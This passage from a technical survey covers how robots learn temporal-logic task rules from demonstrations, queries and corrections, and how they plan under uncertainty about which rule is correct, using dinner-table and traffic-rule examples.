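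In each round, the program finds two automata that fit every answer so far, and a few traces on which they disagree. It uses these traces, without sorting the full set, to form one label question and one comparison, choosing those that would leave the fewest candidate automata after the least helpful answer. A SAT solver finds the automata, and each comparison adds the constraint that an automaton that accepts the worse trace must also accept the better one.

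The user sets a penalty for each type of question. The program picks between the two questions by weighing their penalties against how many candidates each should eliminate, in the worst case and judging by earlier answers. If the person often says two traces are incomparable, the program asks for labels more often.

Shah and colleagues tested this on the drying rule from the recharging task. A program acted as the teacher, ranking behaviours in a random order that respected the rule and left about a tenth of the pairs incomparable. Each time the penalty for asking for a label doubled, the learner replaced labels with comparisons, about two for each label. A version of Angluin's method needed 11 labels. The new learner could use fewer labels but asked more questions in total. Both learners also needed counterexamples to wrong guesses, which the program supplied.

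A second simulated test used rules with two thresholds, such as how long a car passenger will wait and how close the car may come to others. About 2.4 comparisons replaced each label. When labels still took little effort, allowing comparisons sometimes increased the number of labels as well.

At these rates, comparisons save effort only if making one takes the person less than about half the effort of giving a label. Shah and colleagues cite studies in which people found comparisons easier and made fewer mistakes with them, but two of the three studies compared choices with graded rating scales, which are harder to use consistently than a yes or no.

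The method can also detect some mistakes in the person's answers. If the person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the answers form a loop, which the program can find by checking the recorded preferences. If the person prefers a rejected run to an accepted one, no automaton fits, and the solver identifies a set of answers that conflict. In both cases the person can correct or withdraw an answer. The method cannot detect a wrong answer that contradicts nothing else, so the learner treats it as correct.

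## Asking people questions and using their corrections

The three plate-first demonstrations fit both the rule "both pieces arrive, in any order, no contact" and the same rule with "plate before bowl" added, and a fourth plate-first run would too. The learner can instead show the person the run ∅, {b}, {p, b}, in which the bowl goes down first, and ask whether it is acceptable. A "yes" eliminates the rule with the ordering, and a "no" eliminates the rule without it. The run has to be correct in every other respect, because if the arm also touched the centrepiece, the run would violate both rules and a "no" would eliminate neither.

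### Which run to ask about

The version space is the set of candidate formulas that agree with every label so far. Of the 16 different formulas in the table template, 12 fit the three demonstrations. They come from six options, each with or without G¬t: no requirement, F p, F b, F p ∧ F b, ¬b U p, and F b ∧ (¬b U p).

Suppose the 12 candidates are equally probable. If a of n candidates accept a run, a "yes" from the person has probability a/n and removes the n − a candidates that reject the run. A "no" has probability (n − a)/n and removes the a candidates that accept it. The expected number removed is 2a(n − a)/n, which is largest when the candidates split evenly.

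| Run shown to the person | Candidates that accept it | Expected number removed |
|---|---|---|
| another plate-first run, no contact | 12 of 12 | 0 |
| bowl first: ∅, {b}, {p, b} | 8 of 12 | 5.3 |
| contact: ∅, {p}, {p, t}, {p, b} | 6 of 12 | 6 |
| no bowl: ∅, {p} | 6 of 12 | 6 |

A person who has the intended rule in mind first rejects the run with contact, leaving six candidates. They then reject the run without a bowl, leaving three, and finally the bowl-first run, leaving one. A person who doesn't care about the order has to answer a fourth question, because F b and F p ∧ F b both remain. No strategy can always finish in three questions, since three yes-or-no answers have only eight possible combinations.

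### Comparing a hypothesis with its rivals

Roy and Huang apply this idea to version spaces with millions of formulas. Their learner works through formula sizes in increasing order:

1. The person labels ten starting traces.
2. The program builds all formulas of the current size, up to a limit on how deeply temporal operators may be nested, and keeps those that agree with the labels. The smallest formula in the version space becomes the hypothesis.
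3. The program picks another candidate, the rival, and looks for a trace on which it disagrees with the hypothesis. If no such trace exists, the two are equivalent, and the program drops the rival without asking anything.
4. Otherwise the person labels the trace. The label refutes either the hypothesis or the rival, and the program also removes every other candidate that disagrees with it. If the hypothesis was wrong, the rival replaces it.
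5. When no remaining candidate differs from the hypothesis, the program moves on to the next size, and it stops at a preset maximum.

To find a distinguishing trace, the program first tries a pool of up to 5,000 short traces. If none works, it uses formula progression, which rewrites a formula after each step into the condition that the rest of the trace must meet. For example, with ¬b U p and F p, reading ∅ leaves both formulas unchanged, and reading {p} turns both into "true". Reading {b} turns ¬b U p into "false" but leaves F p unchanged, so reading {p} next satisfies only F p. The program explores these pairs of rewritten formulas in order of trace length, so it finds a shortest distinguishing trace, such as {b}, {p}.

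A person may find that trace hard to judge because the bowl disappears when the plate arrives. If the search also follows a model of the environment in which every run starts with an empty table and placed pieces stay put, it produces ∅, {b}, {p, b} instead.

Roy and Huang prove that the final formula is equivalent to the person's rule if the rule lies within the searched class, the labels are correct and the program compares the hypothesis with every rival. Each question removes at least one group of equivalent formulas and never removes the group that contains the person's rule. The number of questions after the starting traces is therefore at most the number of groups minus one. With an environment model, the same argument shows only that the final formula and the person's rule agree on every trace that can occur in that environment.

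### Sixteen labels from a program that knows the answer

The experiments used 36 target formulas. Twenty were over arbitrary traces of three propositions ("free traces"), and 16 were tasks in four small simulated environments, such as fetching coffee before going to the office. When the program compared all rival formulas, it found one equivalent to the target in all 180 runs. It used an average of 16.2 labels on free traces and 12.5 in the environments, or 6.2 and 2.5 more than the ten starting traces. The 2.5 is probably too low, because some environment runs needed only five labels in total, so their starting samples must have contained repeats that weren't counted as separate labels.

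A program played the teacher by evaluating the target formula on each trace. It never made a mistake or got tired, and it could judge any sequence of propositions without having to picture it. The learner also knew the size of the target to within one. Raising the size limit from eight to nine took a run from about 8 seconds to 70, with 31 million formulas and 3.4 gigabytes of memory. (The variant that used a SAT solver needed less memory but was slower at every size.)

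Comparing all rivals was important. Another version looked at only three rivals per round and stopped if none of them led to a question. Depending on the order in which it considered rivals, it succeeded in 64 to 100 of the 100 runs on free traces, but in only 40 to 64 of the 80 runs in environments. It did worst on free traces when it started with the rivals most similar to the hypothesis, because these were often the same formula written differently.

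Random testing can catch such failures. If the person labels P fresh random traces, a formula that is wrong on more than a fraction ln(1/δ)/P of all random traces passes every test with probability at most δ. With P = 60 and δ = 0.05, this fraction is 5%. On free traces, 60 tests exposed all 44 wrong formulas, but in the environments they exposed only 3 of 135, and 300 tests exposed 21. An agent that moves at random seldom gets far enough into a task for the wrong and correct formulas to give different labels. The undetected wrong formulas mislabeled at most 0.2% of random runs, but a planner doesn't move at random and may take a wrongly permitted shortcut every time.

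### Hints in words

A label does not include a reason, so Roy and Huang let the learner ask, once per run, what kind of problem occurred. The person can answer that something unwanted happened, something is missing, the order is wrong, a task is unfinished, or something happens too often or too seldom. A more detailed question asks for the requirement itself, such as "every pickup must be followed by a delivery", and the program needs the answer translated into a formula.

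Each hint describes something every acceptable run should have, but need not describe the whole rule. In one example the target was "after every pickup there is a delivery, with no other pickup in between". The hint about deliveries left out the condition on other pickups, so the learner still had to show the trace {pickup}, {pickup}, {deliver}, which the teacher rejected. The learner needed 16 labels with the hint and 20 without.

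The program can use a hint to decide which rival formulas to compare first (ranking), or it can search the formulas that match the hint and try others only if none of those fits the labels (pruning).

| Hint about the kind of problem | Labels, free traces | Labels, environments | Runs that found the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 16.2 | 12.5 | 180 of 180 |
| correct, ranking | 16.0 | 12.4 | 180 of 180 |
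| correct, pruning | 14.6 | 10.5 | 180 of 180 |
| wrong, ranking | 15.7 | 12.6 | 180 of 180 |
| wrong, pruning | 13.7 | 8.8 | 117 of 180 |

Correct hints save at most 16% of the labels, about two per run. If the learner prunes with a wrong hint, it can return a formula that fits every label but is not the person's rule. Searches that ended this way partly explain the lower number of labels in the last row. Some of these failures are harmless. For example, when the target was GF a and the detailed hint was wrong, the learner returned FG a, which differs from the target only on the empty trace.

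The simulated teacher also gave better hints than most people would. When asked for a requirement, it picked the strongest one of a standard form that followed from the target but wasn't equivalent to it. The experiment assumed that this requirement had already been translated into a formula. Roy and Huang leave human users, noisy labels and automatic translation to future work.

### Teachers who can judge a whole formula

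Camacho and McIlraith (2019), in *Learning Interpretable Models Expressed in Linear Temporal Logic*, describe a learner that asks only equivalence queries, which ask whether a proposed formula is exactly right. The learner starts with no examples and a size limit of one. It looks for a formula within the limit that fits the examples, raising the limit by one whenever there is none, and asks the teacher about the formula it finds. If the formula is wrong, the teacher supplies a trace on which it and the true rule disagree, and the learner adds the trace to its examples and searches again. Because the true rule fits every example and the learner tries smaller formulas first, the result is a smallest formula equivalent to the rule.

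In this loop, the teacher has to find a trace that reveals an error in the formula. Someone who wants the plate first and sees the formula G¬t ∧ F p ∧ F b has to notice that it allows the bowl to go first. If they overlook this and answer "yes", learning ends with the wrong rule. If they were instead asked to label a bowl-first run, they would only have to look at the run.

Alexis Linard and Jana Tůmová published an active learner for STL in 2020. According to Roy and Huang, it builds a decision tree from labelled signals and asks equivalence queries, which were answered in the experiments by measuring the distance to the target formula. It converged in these tests, but there is no proof of convergence.

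Membership queries are enough to find a single numerical limit. Suppose the person accepts a run with a peak speed of 0.38 metres per second and rejects one at 0.62. The learner can show a run at 0.50, then one at the midpoint of the remaining interval, and so on. After four answers it knows the limit to within 0.015 metres per second, whereas further careful demonstrations might never come close to the limit.

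### One example and a sentence

Programs can also obtain rejected traces without asking for them. In *Interactive Synthesis of Temporal Specifications from Examples and Natural Language*, Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar (2020) start with a single demonstration and a sentence describing the task. They assume that people do no more than necessary, so if the person stops after placing the bowl, stopping earlier or leaving out any action must have been unacceptable.

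In the table-setting example, the demonstration ∅, {p}, {p, b} yields the rejected traces ∅, {p} and ∅, {b}. Together, these traces reduce the 12 candidates to four, leaving open only whether contact and order matter. The assumption fails when people add something optional. If the person also puts out a napkin because it looks nice, the learner infers that a napkin is required.

LtlTalk uses the words of the person's sentence to choose a small number of likely formulas, then constructs situations that satisfy some of these formulas but not others. In the paper's example, the person types "take one red item from (7,4)" and steers a simulated robot to that tile, where it picks up a red item. The candidates include "pick one red item there", "pick one item there", "pick every red item there" and a rule about crossing a wet tile first. LtlTalk shows a world with only a green item on the tile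 and the robot taking it, which the person rejects. It then shows a world with two red items, in which the robot takes one of them without crossing a wet tile. The person accepts this, which leaves only the intended rule, "pick one red item there".

Changing the world lets the learner distinguish specifications that no question about the original world could separate. If only one item lay on the tile, "one red item" and "every red item" would accept the same runs in that world. In the table example, the learner could ask about the centrepiece by moving it into the arm's way.

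Gavran and colleagues report that LtlTalk learned most of their tasks in under 20 seconds with fewer than four questions. It also generalises the user's wording, so it later understands "take every triangle item from (4,0)". However, Roy and Huang object that if the true rule is not among the few formulas LtlTalk generates, the user's answers cannot recover it. LtlTalk also covers only formulas that a finite run can satisfy regardless of what happens afterwards. This excludes "never touch the centrepiece", since contact could always come later, but allows "no contact until the bowl is in place". *Interactive Learning from Natural Language and Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (2022) similarly combines a sentence, demonstrations and questions for STL.

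### A robot that performs the run it is unsure about

A robot can ask a question by performing a run and having a person say whether it was acceptable. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (Shah, Wadhwania and Shah, 2020) adds such questions to the Bayesian model from the dinner-table experiments. The learner assigns a probability to each formula, so the probability that a run is acceptable is the sum of the probabilities of the formulas that accept it. The robot performs the run for which this sum is closest to one half.

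In their example, the robot assigns probability 0.3 to "no fork, and the plate before the bowl" and 0.7 to "no fork, and the bowl at some point". Placing the fork is certainly wrong, and placing the plate and then the bowl is certainly right, so neither run is worth showing. Placing only the bowl is acceptable with probability 0.7, so that is the best run to ask about. To produce it, the program tracks what remains to be done under each formula, chooses the most uncertain outcome as its goal, and plans a run that ends there.

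These questions depend on how well the probabilities reflect the evidence. With the published settings for the dinner-table model, three contact-free demonstrations bring the odds of G¬t (never touch the centrepiece) to 32 to 1, even if the centrepiece was out of reach. The robot then assigns only a 3% probability to contact being acceptable, so it will probably ask about something else instead of touching the centrepiece to ask about contact.

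Shah and colleagues compared three ways of teaching in simulation, with the same total number of runs for each:

- Active: two demonstrations, then one to six runs that the learner chose and the teacher judged.
- Random: two demonstrations, then runs of random actions that the teacher judged.
- Batch: demonstrations only.

In 200 trials for each number of questions, the active learner's belief was closest to the true formula, and its lead grew with the number of runs. The batch learner was about as confident as the active one but less accurate. Shah and colleagues suggest that repeated, identical demonstrations pushed it towards rules that were too strict, in the same way that the dinner-table experiment produced a rule placing the fork before the spoon. The simulation drew the true formulas from the learner's own prior, which favours the model.

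In the user study, 27 people taught a robot arm to set a table with five objects, 15 in person and 12 by remote control. Everyone gave two demonstrations and judged three runs that the robot chose. The robot then set the table three times. Twenty-one people taught a setting with all five objects, in which the dinner plate, small plate and bowl had to be placed in that order. The other six taught a setting where only the dinner plate and bowl were required, the knife and fork were optional, and the small plate was forbidden.

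The robot made no mistakes in any of the final runs. The most probable formula was exactly right for 14 of the 21 participants with the full setting and 2 of the 6 with the optional cutlery. It was one clause off for four more participants with the full setting and two more with the optional cutlery. As in the dinner-table experiments, a rule that is too strict still leads to a correct table. The optional cutlery tests whether the learner recognises when the task leaves a choice open, but six people are too few to say how often it does. All participants used the active method, so the study shows that people can teach the robot this way, but the evidence that the questions help comes from the simulation.

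### Four kinds of correction

In the methods described so far, the program chooses what to ask. A person watching the robot may also step in unprompted by changing an earlier label, repairing a run, naming a mistake or editing the rule. The table shows how some of these corrections affect the 12 candidates that fit the three demonstrations.

| What the person does | Candidates left |
|---|---|
| rejects a run with the bowl first and contact, without giving a reason | 8 |
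| rejects it and says that the arm touched the centrepiece | 6 |
| rejects it and says that the bowl went down before the plate | 4 |
| rejects it and names both mistakes | 2 |
| pushes the arm clear of the centrepiece, and calls the original run unacceptable | 6 |
| makes the same push, but only prefers the new run | 12 |
| edits the displayed rule until it says what they want | 1 |

A repaired run gives one rejected and one accepted trace. In this example, the rejected trace is ∅, {p}, {p, t}, {p, b} and the accepted one is ∅, {p}, {p}, {p, b}, so they differ only in whether t holds at step 2. Any formula that doesn't mention t is either true of both traces or false of both, so the pair rules out all such formulas, including those outside the template. Two unrelated traces usually differ in many places, and the learner can choose a formula based on any of those differences.

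This only works if the original run was unacceptable. Someone may push the arm aside because they prefer more room, even though the original run was acceptable. The learner should then treat the push as a comparison, which eliminates nothing here because none of the 12 candidates accepts the original run and rejects the repaired one. A robot can't distinguish these cases from the push alone, but it can ask whether the original run would have been acceptable.

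Naming a mistake works like a hint. It is strong evidence when the person names a real requirement, but it doesn't show that the rest of the demonstration was acceptable. If the person says "you touched the centrepiece", the order of the pieces may still have been wrong.

A person who understands the formula can settle the whole specification with one edit. The learner can also check the edited formula against earlier evidence. If someone mistakenly writes that the bowl must come first, the edited formula rejects all three of their demonstrations, and the learner can show them one.

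Changing a label is different because it can bring eliminated formulas back. Suppose the person accepts a bowl-first run by mistake, which leaves eight candidates, and later changes the answer to "no". The four formulas that reject the run are the ones the first answer eliminated. A learner that permanently deleted them would have no candidates left, so a learner has to keep the old labels and rebuild the version space from them. Roy and Huang's algorithm assumes that labels are correct and has no rebuilding step. Adding one should be feasible, because their program already stores smaller formulas that failed to fit and uses them to build larger ones.

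### When no candidate survives

The version space can become empty because the person made a mistake, a sensor misread something, the rule is too complicated for the class being searched, or the rule depends on something the propositions leave out.

The last case is easy to recognise when two runs produce identical traces but get different labels, for example because the plate is upside down in one of them. Then either one of the labels is wrong or somebody has to add a proposition.

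In other cases, a large enough formula always fits the person's answers. Suppose the person rejects the bowl-first run ∅, {b}, {p, b} but later accepts ∅, {b}, {b}, {p, b}, the same run with a pause. Formulas built from G, F and U ignore pauses, so no candidate in the template fits both answers. With the operator X, the learner can find a formula that fits both, but it would make the pause part of the rule. Camacho and McIlraith's loop would do this automatically, since it allows larger formulas after every conflict.

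A more careful learner would first look for the smallest set of labels whose removal leaves at least one candidate. Here, dropping either of the two bowl-first answers is enough, so the program can show the person both runs side by side and ask again. If they stand by both answers, allowing larger formulas makes sense. Rechecking these answers may be a better use of the person's time than further questions, since any formula must fit the mistaken answer as well as each new one.

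### Revising people's own traffic rules

People also change their minds about rules once they see the consequences. In *Improving user specifications for robot behavior through active preference learning*, Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues (2020) asked 31 people to write traffic rules for a transport robot in a simulated industrial facility. Participants each created between 10 and 38 rules by drawing roads, speed-limit zones and areas to avoid on a map. The robot initially followed all the rules, even when this meant a long detour.

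Each participant then chose between two routes for the same delivery, up to 20 times. One was the best route so far, and the other usually broke some rule but saved time. The interface showed how long both routes took and which areas or speed limits they violated.

The learner keeps all the rules but gives each a weight w, measured in seconds. The map is a network of short segments, and a route's adjusted time is its travel time plus w for each segment where it breaks the rule. Following a road in the right direction has a negative weight, so it lowers the adjusted time. Suppose the route that obeys the rule takes 60 seconds, and a shortcut takes 40 seconds but crosses ten segments of an area to avoid. If the person picks the shortcut, 40 + 10w is at most 60, so w is at most 2. If they pick the longer route, w is at least 2.

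The version space here is the set of all weights that satisfy these inequalities. The learner doesn't need to distinguish between two sets of weights that lead to the same routes.

Thirty of the 31 participants accepted at least one route that departed from their rules. They chose the new route in 44% of the comparisons, and for 62% of the deliveries they saw, they at some point rejected the route that followed every rule. Before the revision, deliveries took on average 1.81 times as long as they would have without any rules. After the revision, the ratio was 1.55, about 14% lower. People with more rules tended to accept more departures, but there was no such correlation among the ten participants who had used the system before.

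The time saved does not directly measure whether the final rules were better. The learner started with the highest possible weights and could only lower them, so the most likely effect was a faster and less predictable robot. Participants rated how well they had specified the robot's behaviour at about 7.5 to 7.9 out of 10 both before and after the revision. The comparisons displayed the seconds saved, but the pedestrians whom the rules may have protected existed only in the description, so a safety officer in a real factory might choose differently.

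Four of the 31 participants made choices that contradicted each other, which left no possible weights. The learner can detect such contradictions only between choices about different deliveries, so other participants' answers may also have contained mistakes. Wilde and colleagues attribute the contradictions to their model's assumption that people always pick the route with the lower cost. They have since proposed a probabilistic version and tested it in simulation.

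Some participants were frustrated at having to choose between two bad routes. Others rejected a shortcut because it broke both a minor and a major rule, although they would have accepted breaking the minor one alone. Participants could only answer by choosing a route, so they could not explain this to the learner. Almost half of the participants wanted to edit their rules during the comparisons, which the interface did not allow.

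## Acting while the rule is still uncertain

A robot may have to start work before the evidence identifies a single formula. After three plate-first demonstrations, the Bayesian learner with the published forest prior gives odds of 5 to 4 in favour of "both pieces, any order, no contact" over the same rule with "plate before bowl" added. A planner that adopts the more probable formula may put the bowl down first whenever that is quicker. If it does, it breaks the person's rule with probability 4/9, although a plate-first run would have satisfied both formulas.

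*Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* (Shah, Li and Shah, 2019) gives the planner the whole probability distribution over formulas, along with a labelling function and an MDP without a reward. The distribution doesn't have to come from a particular learner, and could come from demonstrations or from several experts who each supply a formula.

### Four criteria

A run either satisfies a single formula or doesn't, but there is no one obvious meaning of satisfying a distribution. Shah and colleagues propose four. Let s(φ) be +1 if the run satisfies φ and −1 if it does not. The reward for a run is then:

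- Most likely: s(φ*), where φ* is the most probable formula.
- Maximum coverage: Σ s(φ) over all candidates, whatever their probabilities.
- Minimum regret: Σ P(φ) · s(φ) over all candidates.
- Chance constrained: the user picks a risk level δ. The planner takes formulas in order of probability until their total reaches at least 1 − δ, drops the rest, and computes Σ P(φ) · s(φ) over those it kept.

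The minimum-regret reward equals twice the probability that the run is acceptable, minus one, so maximising it means choosing the run most likely to be acceptable.

Suppose there are six candidate formulas. The first three have probabilities 0.35, 0.25 and 0.20, and the last three share the remaining 0.20 equally. The robot has three possible plans. Plan x satisfies only the first formula, plan y satisfies the second and third, and plan z satisfies the last three.

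| Criterion | Plan x | Plan y | Plan z | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 1 | −1 | −1 | x |
| Maximum coverage | −4 | −2 | 0 | z |
| Minimum regret | −0.30 | −0.10 | −0.60 | y |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 (keeps three formulas) | −0.10 | 0.10 | −0.80 | y |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.5 (keeps two formulas) | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.60 | x |

The chance-constrained criterion picks y for any δ below 0.4 and x from 0.4 upwards, because the planner drops the third formula at that point. It never picks z. Despite its name, it doesn't always keep the probability of failure below δ. For example, at δ = 0.1 it picks y, which is unacceptable with probability 0.55. The limit holds only when a single run can satisfy all the formulas the planner kept.

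Maximum coverage can perform badly when probabilities are uneven. In one of Shah and colleagues' toy worlds, two compatible formulas have probabilities 0.05 and 0.15, and a third, which conflicts with both, has 0.8. Maximum coverage satisfies the first two, so its run violates the correct formula with probability 0.8. Shah and colleagues recommend maximum coverage for formulas from different experts, where each expert counts equally, and minimum regret for formulas inferred from demonstrations. They suggest the other two criteria when computing time is short and a few formulas hold most of the probability.

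The way a learner writes its formulas can also affect its choice. The dinner-table template allows redundant clauses, such as F p next to "plate before bowl", so two formulas in the distribution can be equivalent. If the first formula in the example appeared as two equivalent versions with probability 0.175 each, the most-likely criterion would switch from x to y. Maximum coverage counts each extra version as another formula. Minimum regret gives the same answer however the learner splits the probability among equivalent versions.

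When one run can satisfy every candidate, minimum regret asks for all of them. In another toy world the three candidates each require a visit to a different place, with probabilities 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25. The trained agent visited all three places, though the person presumably wanted only one. With δ = 0.3, the chance-constrained agent had to visit only the two more probable places. (Shah and colleagues write of a similar case that the agent relaxes its requirements as risk tolerance decreases. By their definition it relaxes them as δ grows.)

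None of the rewards accounts for the effort of complying. Apart from the slight preference for short runs that discounting adds, the robot therefore follows even a candidate rule with a probability of one in a thousand, unless it conflicts with a more probable one.

### From a distribution to an ordinary planning problem

The rewards depend on the whole run, but standard planning methods need rewards that depend on the current state. Shah and colleagues solve this with formula progression, the step-by-step rewriting that Roy and Huang use to find distinguishing traces. The planner adds a list of what remains of each candidate formula to the state.

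Take the rule G¬t ∧ F b ∧ (¬b U p) with probability 0.3 and the looser rule G¬t ∧ F b with probability 0.7. Their lists can take five forms:

| What has happened | Left of the rule with the order | Left of the looser rule | Minimum-regret reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | G¬t ∧ F b ∧ (¬b U p) | G¬t ∧ F b | 0 |
| plate placed | G¬t ∧ F b | G¬t ∧ F b | 0 |
| plate, then bowl | G¬t | G¬t | 1.0 |
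| bowl before plate | false | G¬t | 0.4 |
| contact with the centrepiece | false | false | −1.0 |

The run ends, and the planner receives its reward, once every candidate formula is true, false or has only prohibitions left. This stopping condition works for formulas that combine prohibitions with goals a finite run can achieve, as the dinner-table template does. However, the planner is not penalized for contact after the last piece is placed, for instance if the arm hits the centrepiece as it withdraws.

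The first rule has four possible remainders and the second has three, which would give 12 combinations, but seven of them can't occur. For example, no run can satisfy the stricter rule and break the looser one. The program therefore starts from the initial list and generates only the combinations that some sequence of events can reach. In the worst case, their number still grows exponentially with the number of candidates, but it stays manageable when the candidates share most of their clauses, as formulas learned from the same demonstrations tend to.

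Shah and colleagues combine the lists with the physical states to get an ordinary MDP, which they solve by Q-learning. The program stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run reward for taking action a in state s. After an action leads to state s′ with reward r, it moves the estimate a little towards r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), where γ is a discount factor just below 1 and the maximum is over the next actions a′. Progress on the formulas doesn't affect how objects move, so one observed movement can update the estimates for every possible list.

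### The dinner table again

Shah and colleagues tested the planner on a distribution that their Bayesian model inferred from 30 of the 71 dinner-table demonstrations. They chose this sample size because it left the most uncertainty. The distribution contained 25 formulas, and the true one was the fourth most probable. A state recorded which of the eight pieces were in place, so there were 256 states, and an action was which piece to place next. In simulation, each placement succeeded with probability 0.8. The propositions covered only the pieces, so the formulas left out the centrepiece.

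Under minimum regret, the 25 formulas produced 3,025 lists and, together with the physical states, an MDP with 774,400 states. Many of these states can't occur, since a list can't still require the bowl when the bowl is already on the table. Q-learning solved the problem on a desktop computer and learned faster and more consistently when each movement updated all the lists. Shah and colleagues then ran each trained policy 20 times on a robot arm and 20,000 times in simulation.

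| Criterion | Formulas used | Lists | Correct on the arm | Correct in simulation | Different orders in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 1 | 193 | 12 of 20 | 9,920 | 10,215 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 353 | 20 of 20 | 19,987 | 4,882 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 449 | 20 of 20 | 19,995 | 4,253 |
| Minimum regret | 25 | 3,025 | 20 of 20 | 19,997 | 1,962 |

The most probable formula left out an ordering that the true rule contains, and the policy based on it failed in half of the simulated runs. Chance would produce roughly that failure rate if the formula left one pair of the three stacked pieces unordered.

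The other three policies almost never failed, with 3, 5 and 13 failures in 20,000 runs. These differences are tiny, and some may be due to the policies choosing actions partly at random. The policies differed more clearly in the variety of orders they used. The minimum-regret policy used fewer than a third of the 6,720 correct orders. It considered 21 formulas that the δ = 0.1 policy ignored. These formulas held at most 10% of the probability, but including them made the set of lists almost seven times as large and cut the number of orders by more than half.

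At δ = 0.3 the planner used only the three most probable formulas, which did not include the true one. It still succeeded in 99.9% of runs, presumably because those three formulas together imposed all the necessary orderings. Satisfying several wrong formulas at once can produce correct behaviour if their errors differ and the extra restrictions are harmless, as they are when setting a dinner table. If two candidate formulas are incompatible, the planner has to choose one without knowing which is right.

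### Unequal harm

Each criterion scores every broken formula −1, whatever the consequences. Suppose every available run breaks some candidate formula. One run breaks a rule about cutlery order, which has probability 0.10, and another breaks a rule against touching a fragile centrepiece, which has probability 0.05. Minimizing regret selects the run that touches the centrepiece, because the rule it breaks is less probable. If touching the centrepiece is 50 times as bad as misplacing cutlery, the expected harm is 50 × 0.05 = 2.5 for that run and 1 × 0.10 = 0.1 for the other.

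A formula is also either satisfied or violated as a whole, so once the robot has broken one clause of a candidate, that candidate gives it no reason to respect the remaining clauses. If the robot places the bowl too early, the rule with the ordering becomes false, and only the looser rule still protects the centrepiece.

Weighting each term by the harm a violation causes would address this difference, but someone would have to supply the weights, and enough minor violations could still outweigh a serious one. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, instead ranks the rules and gives each one a measure of risk and an acceptable threshold. The planner first finds the policies that keep the top rule's risk below its threshold, or as close to it as possible. Among these, it does the same for the second rule, and so on. A car merging onto a highway would then give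 up its three-second gap rather than increase the risk of collision. The risk measure can be the average over the worst outcomes, so that many good outcomes don't mask a rare disaster.

Wongpiromsarn assumes that the rules are known and only their violation is uncertain. The framework allows many sources of uncertainty, which could in principle include uncertainty about which formula is true. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) also uses ranked rules, for cases where no trajectory satisfies them all. The paper lists overly restrictive specifications among the causes, and a learner produces such a specification when it mistakes a habit for a rule. The paper recommends that a safety operator or an automated verifier approve deliberate violations.

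Another option is to exempt the most important rules from learning. *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues, 2026) infers a probabilistic automaton from demonstrations while enforcing prewritten safety rules, so the learned task can never include an unsafe run. The method uses the automaton's probabilities to measure the demonstrator's preferences. The planner treats the environment as an opponent and computes the Pareto front, the strategies that can't improve on either preference or robot cost without getting worse on the other. It therefore weighs compliance against robot cost, which Shah and colleagues leave out. But the planner commits to one learned automaton, so if the learner mistakes an optional step for a compulsory one, every strategy on the front includes it.

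### When no candidate is right

In the earlier example of a bowl that must go on a plate or a mat, every candidate rule was wrong and the learner settled on "no order". A planner that uses this belief can put the bowl on the bare table and still get nearly the maximum reward under any of the four criteria.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, argue that a robot should also estimate how well its best hypothesis explains the person's behaviour. Their hypotheses are cost functions. The probability of a human action u is proportional to e^(−βC(u)), where C(u) is the action's cost, β = 0 describes random behaviour and a large β describes nearly optimal behaviour. Most methods fix β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues infer it along with the cost function and call it situational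 confidence. If a person keeps pushing the robot's arm towards the table and none of the robot's hypotheses involves distance to the table, the estimated β is low for every hypothesis.

A poor fit is harder to notice with temporal formulas, because no demonstration can contradict a formula as loose as "no order". The demonstrations could still reveal the problem by being more regular than the formula predicts. If people placed a plate, a mat and a bowl in random order, the bowl would come first a third of the time, and the probability that it never came first in ten runs would be about 1.7%. A learner that checks many such patterns will find some by accident, so finding one is a reason to ask the person rather than proof that the formula is wrong. Similarly, Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a rich set of hypotheses can usually explain each input fairly well, and that only a lot of varied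 input shows that no single hypothesis explains all of it.

In the setting of *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a robot would typically choose not to act after seeing a human action that is very unlikely under all its hypotheses. Doing nothing is sensible when the candidate formulas are mostly prohibitions, but it violates every formula that contains an "eventually".

A formal guarantee doesn't remove uncertainty about the rule either. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026), which covers a system that translates natural-language instructions into LTL and plans from the result, notes that a plan's correctness is relative to the translated formula, the link between its propositions and real objects, and the modelled actions. The same applies to a plan made from a formula inferred from demonstrations.

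### Whether to stop and ask

In the six-formula example, the best plan is acceptable with probability only 0.45. The robot can raise its overall chance of success to 0.80 by first asking whether plan x would be acceptable, then carrying out x if the answer is yes (probability 0.35) and y if it is no. Asking a second question, about y, raises the chance to 1, since z satisfies all the remaining formulas. If a failure carries a penalty of 1, the first question is worth asking whenever its own penalty is below 0.35.

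The compiled MDP can't support this calculation, because its probabilities are fixed and no action changes them. Including questions would mean tracking which candidates the answers have eliminated as well as progress on each one. In their later robot-training study, Shah and colleagues separate asking from acting. The robot asks whenever a teacher is available and otherwise follows the minimum-regret policy. It never weighs the drawbacks of asking a question against the consequences of a mistake.

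*ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule for when to ask the user for help, though its formulas come from written instructions. A language model builds the formula one operator or proposition at a time. At each step the program keeps a set of possible next pieces, calibrated on past examples so that the finished formula is correct with a probability the user chooses. If the set has one member, the program continues. If it has several, a second model produces its own set, and the program keeps only the pieces found in both. The user chooses if several pieces are still left, and the translation stops if none are. The paper reports success rates of up to 99% with a user intervention rate of 0.378%. In one comparison, the second model cut the share of formulas that needed the user's help from 36.5% to 4%. The guarantee assumes that new instructions resemble the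 calibration examples, and it limits how often errors occur but not how serious they are.

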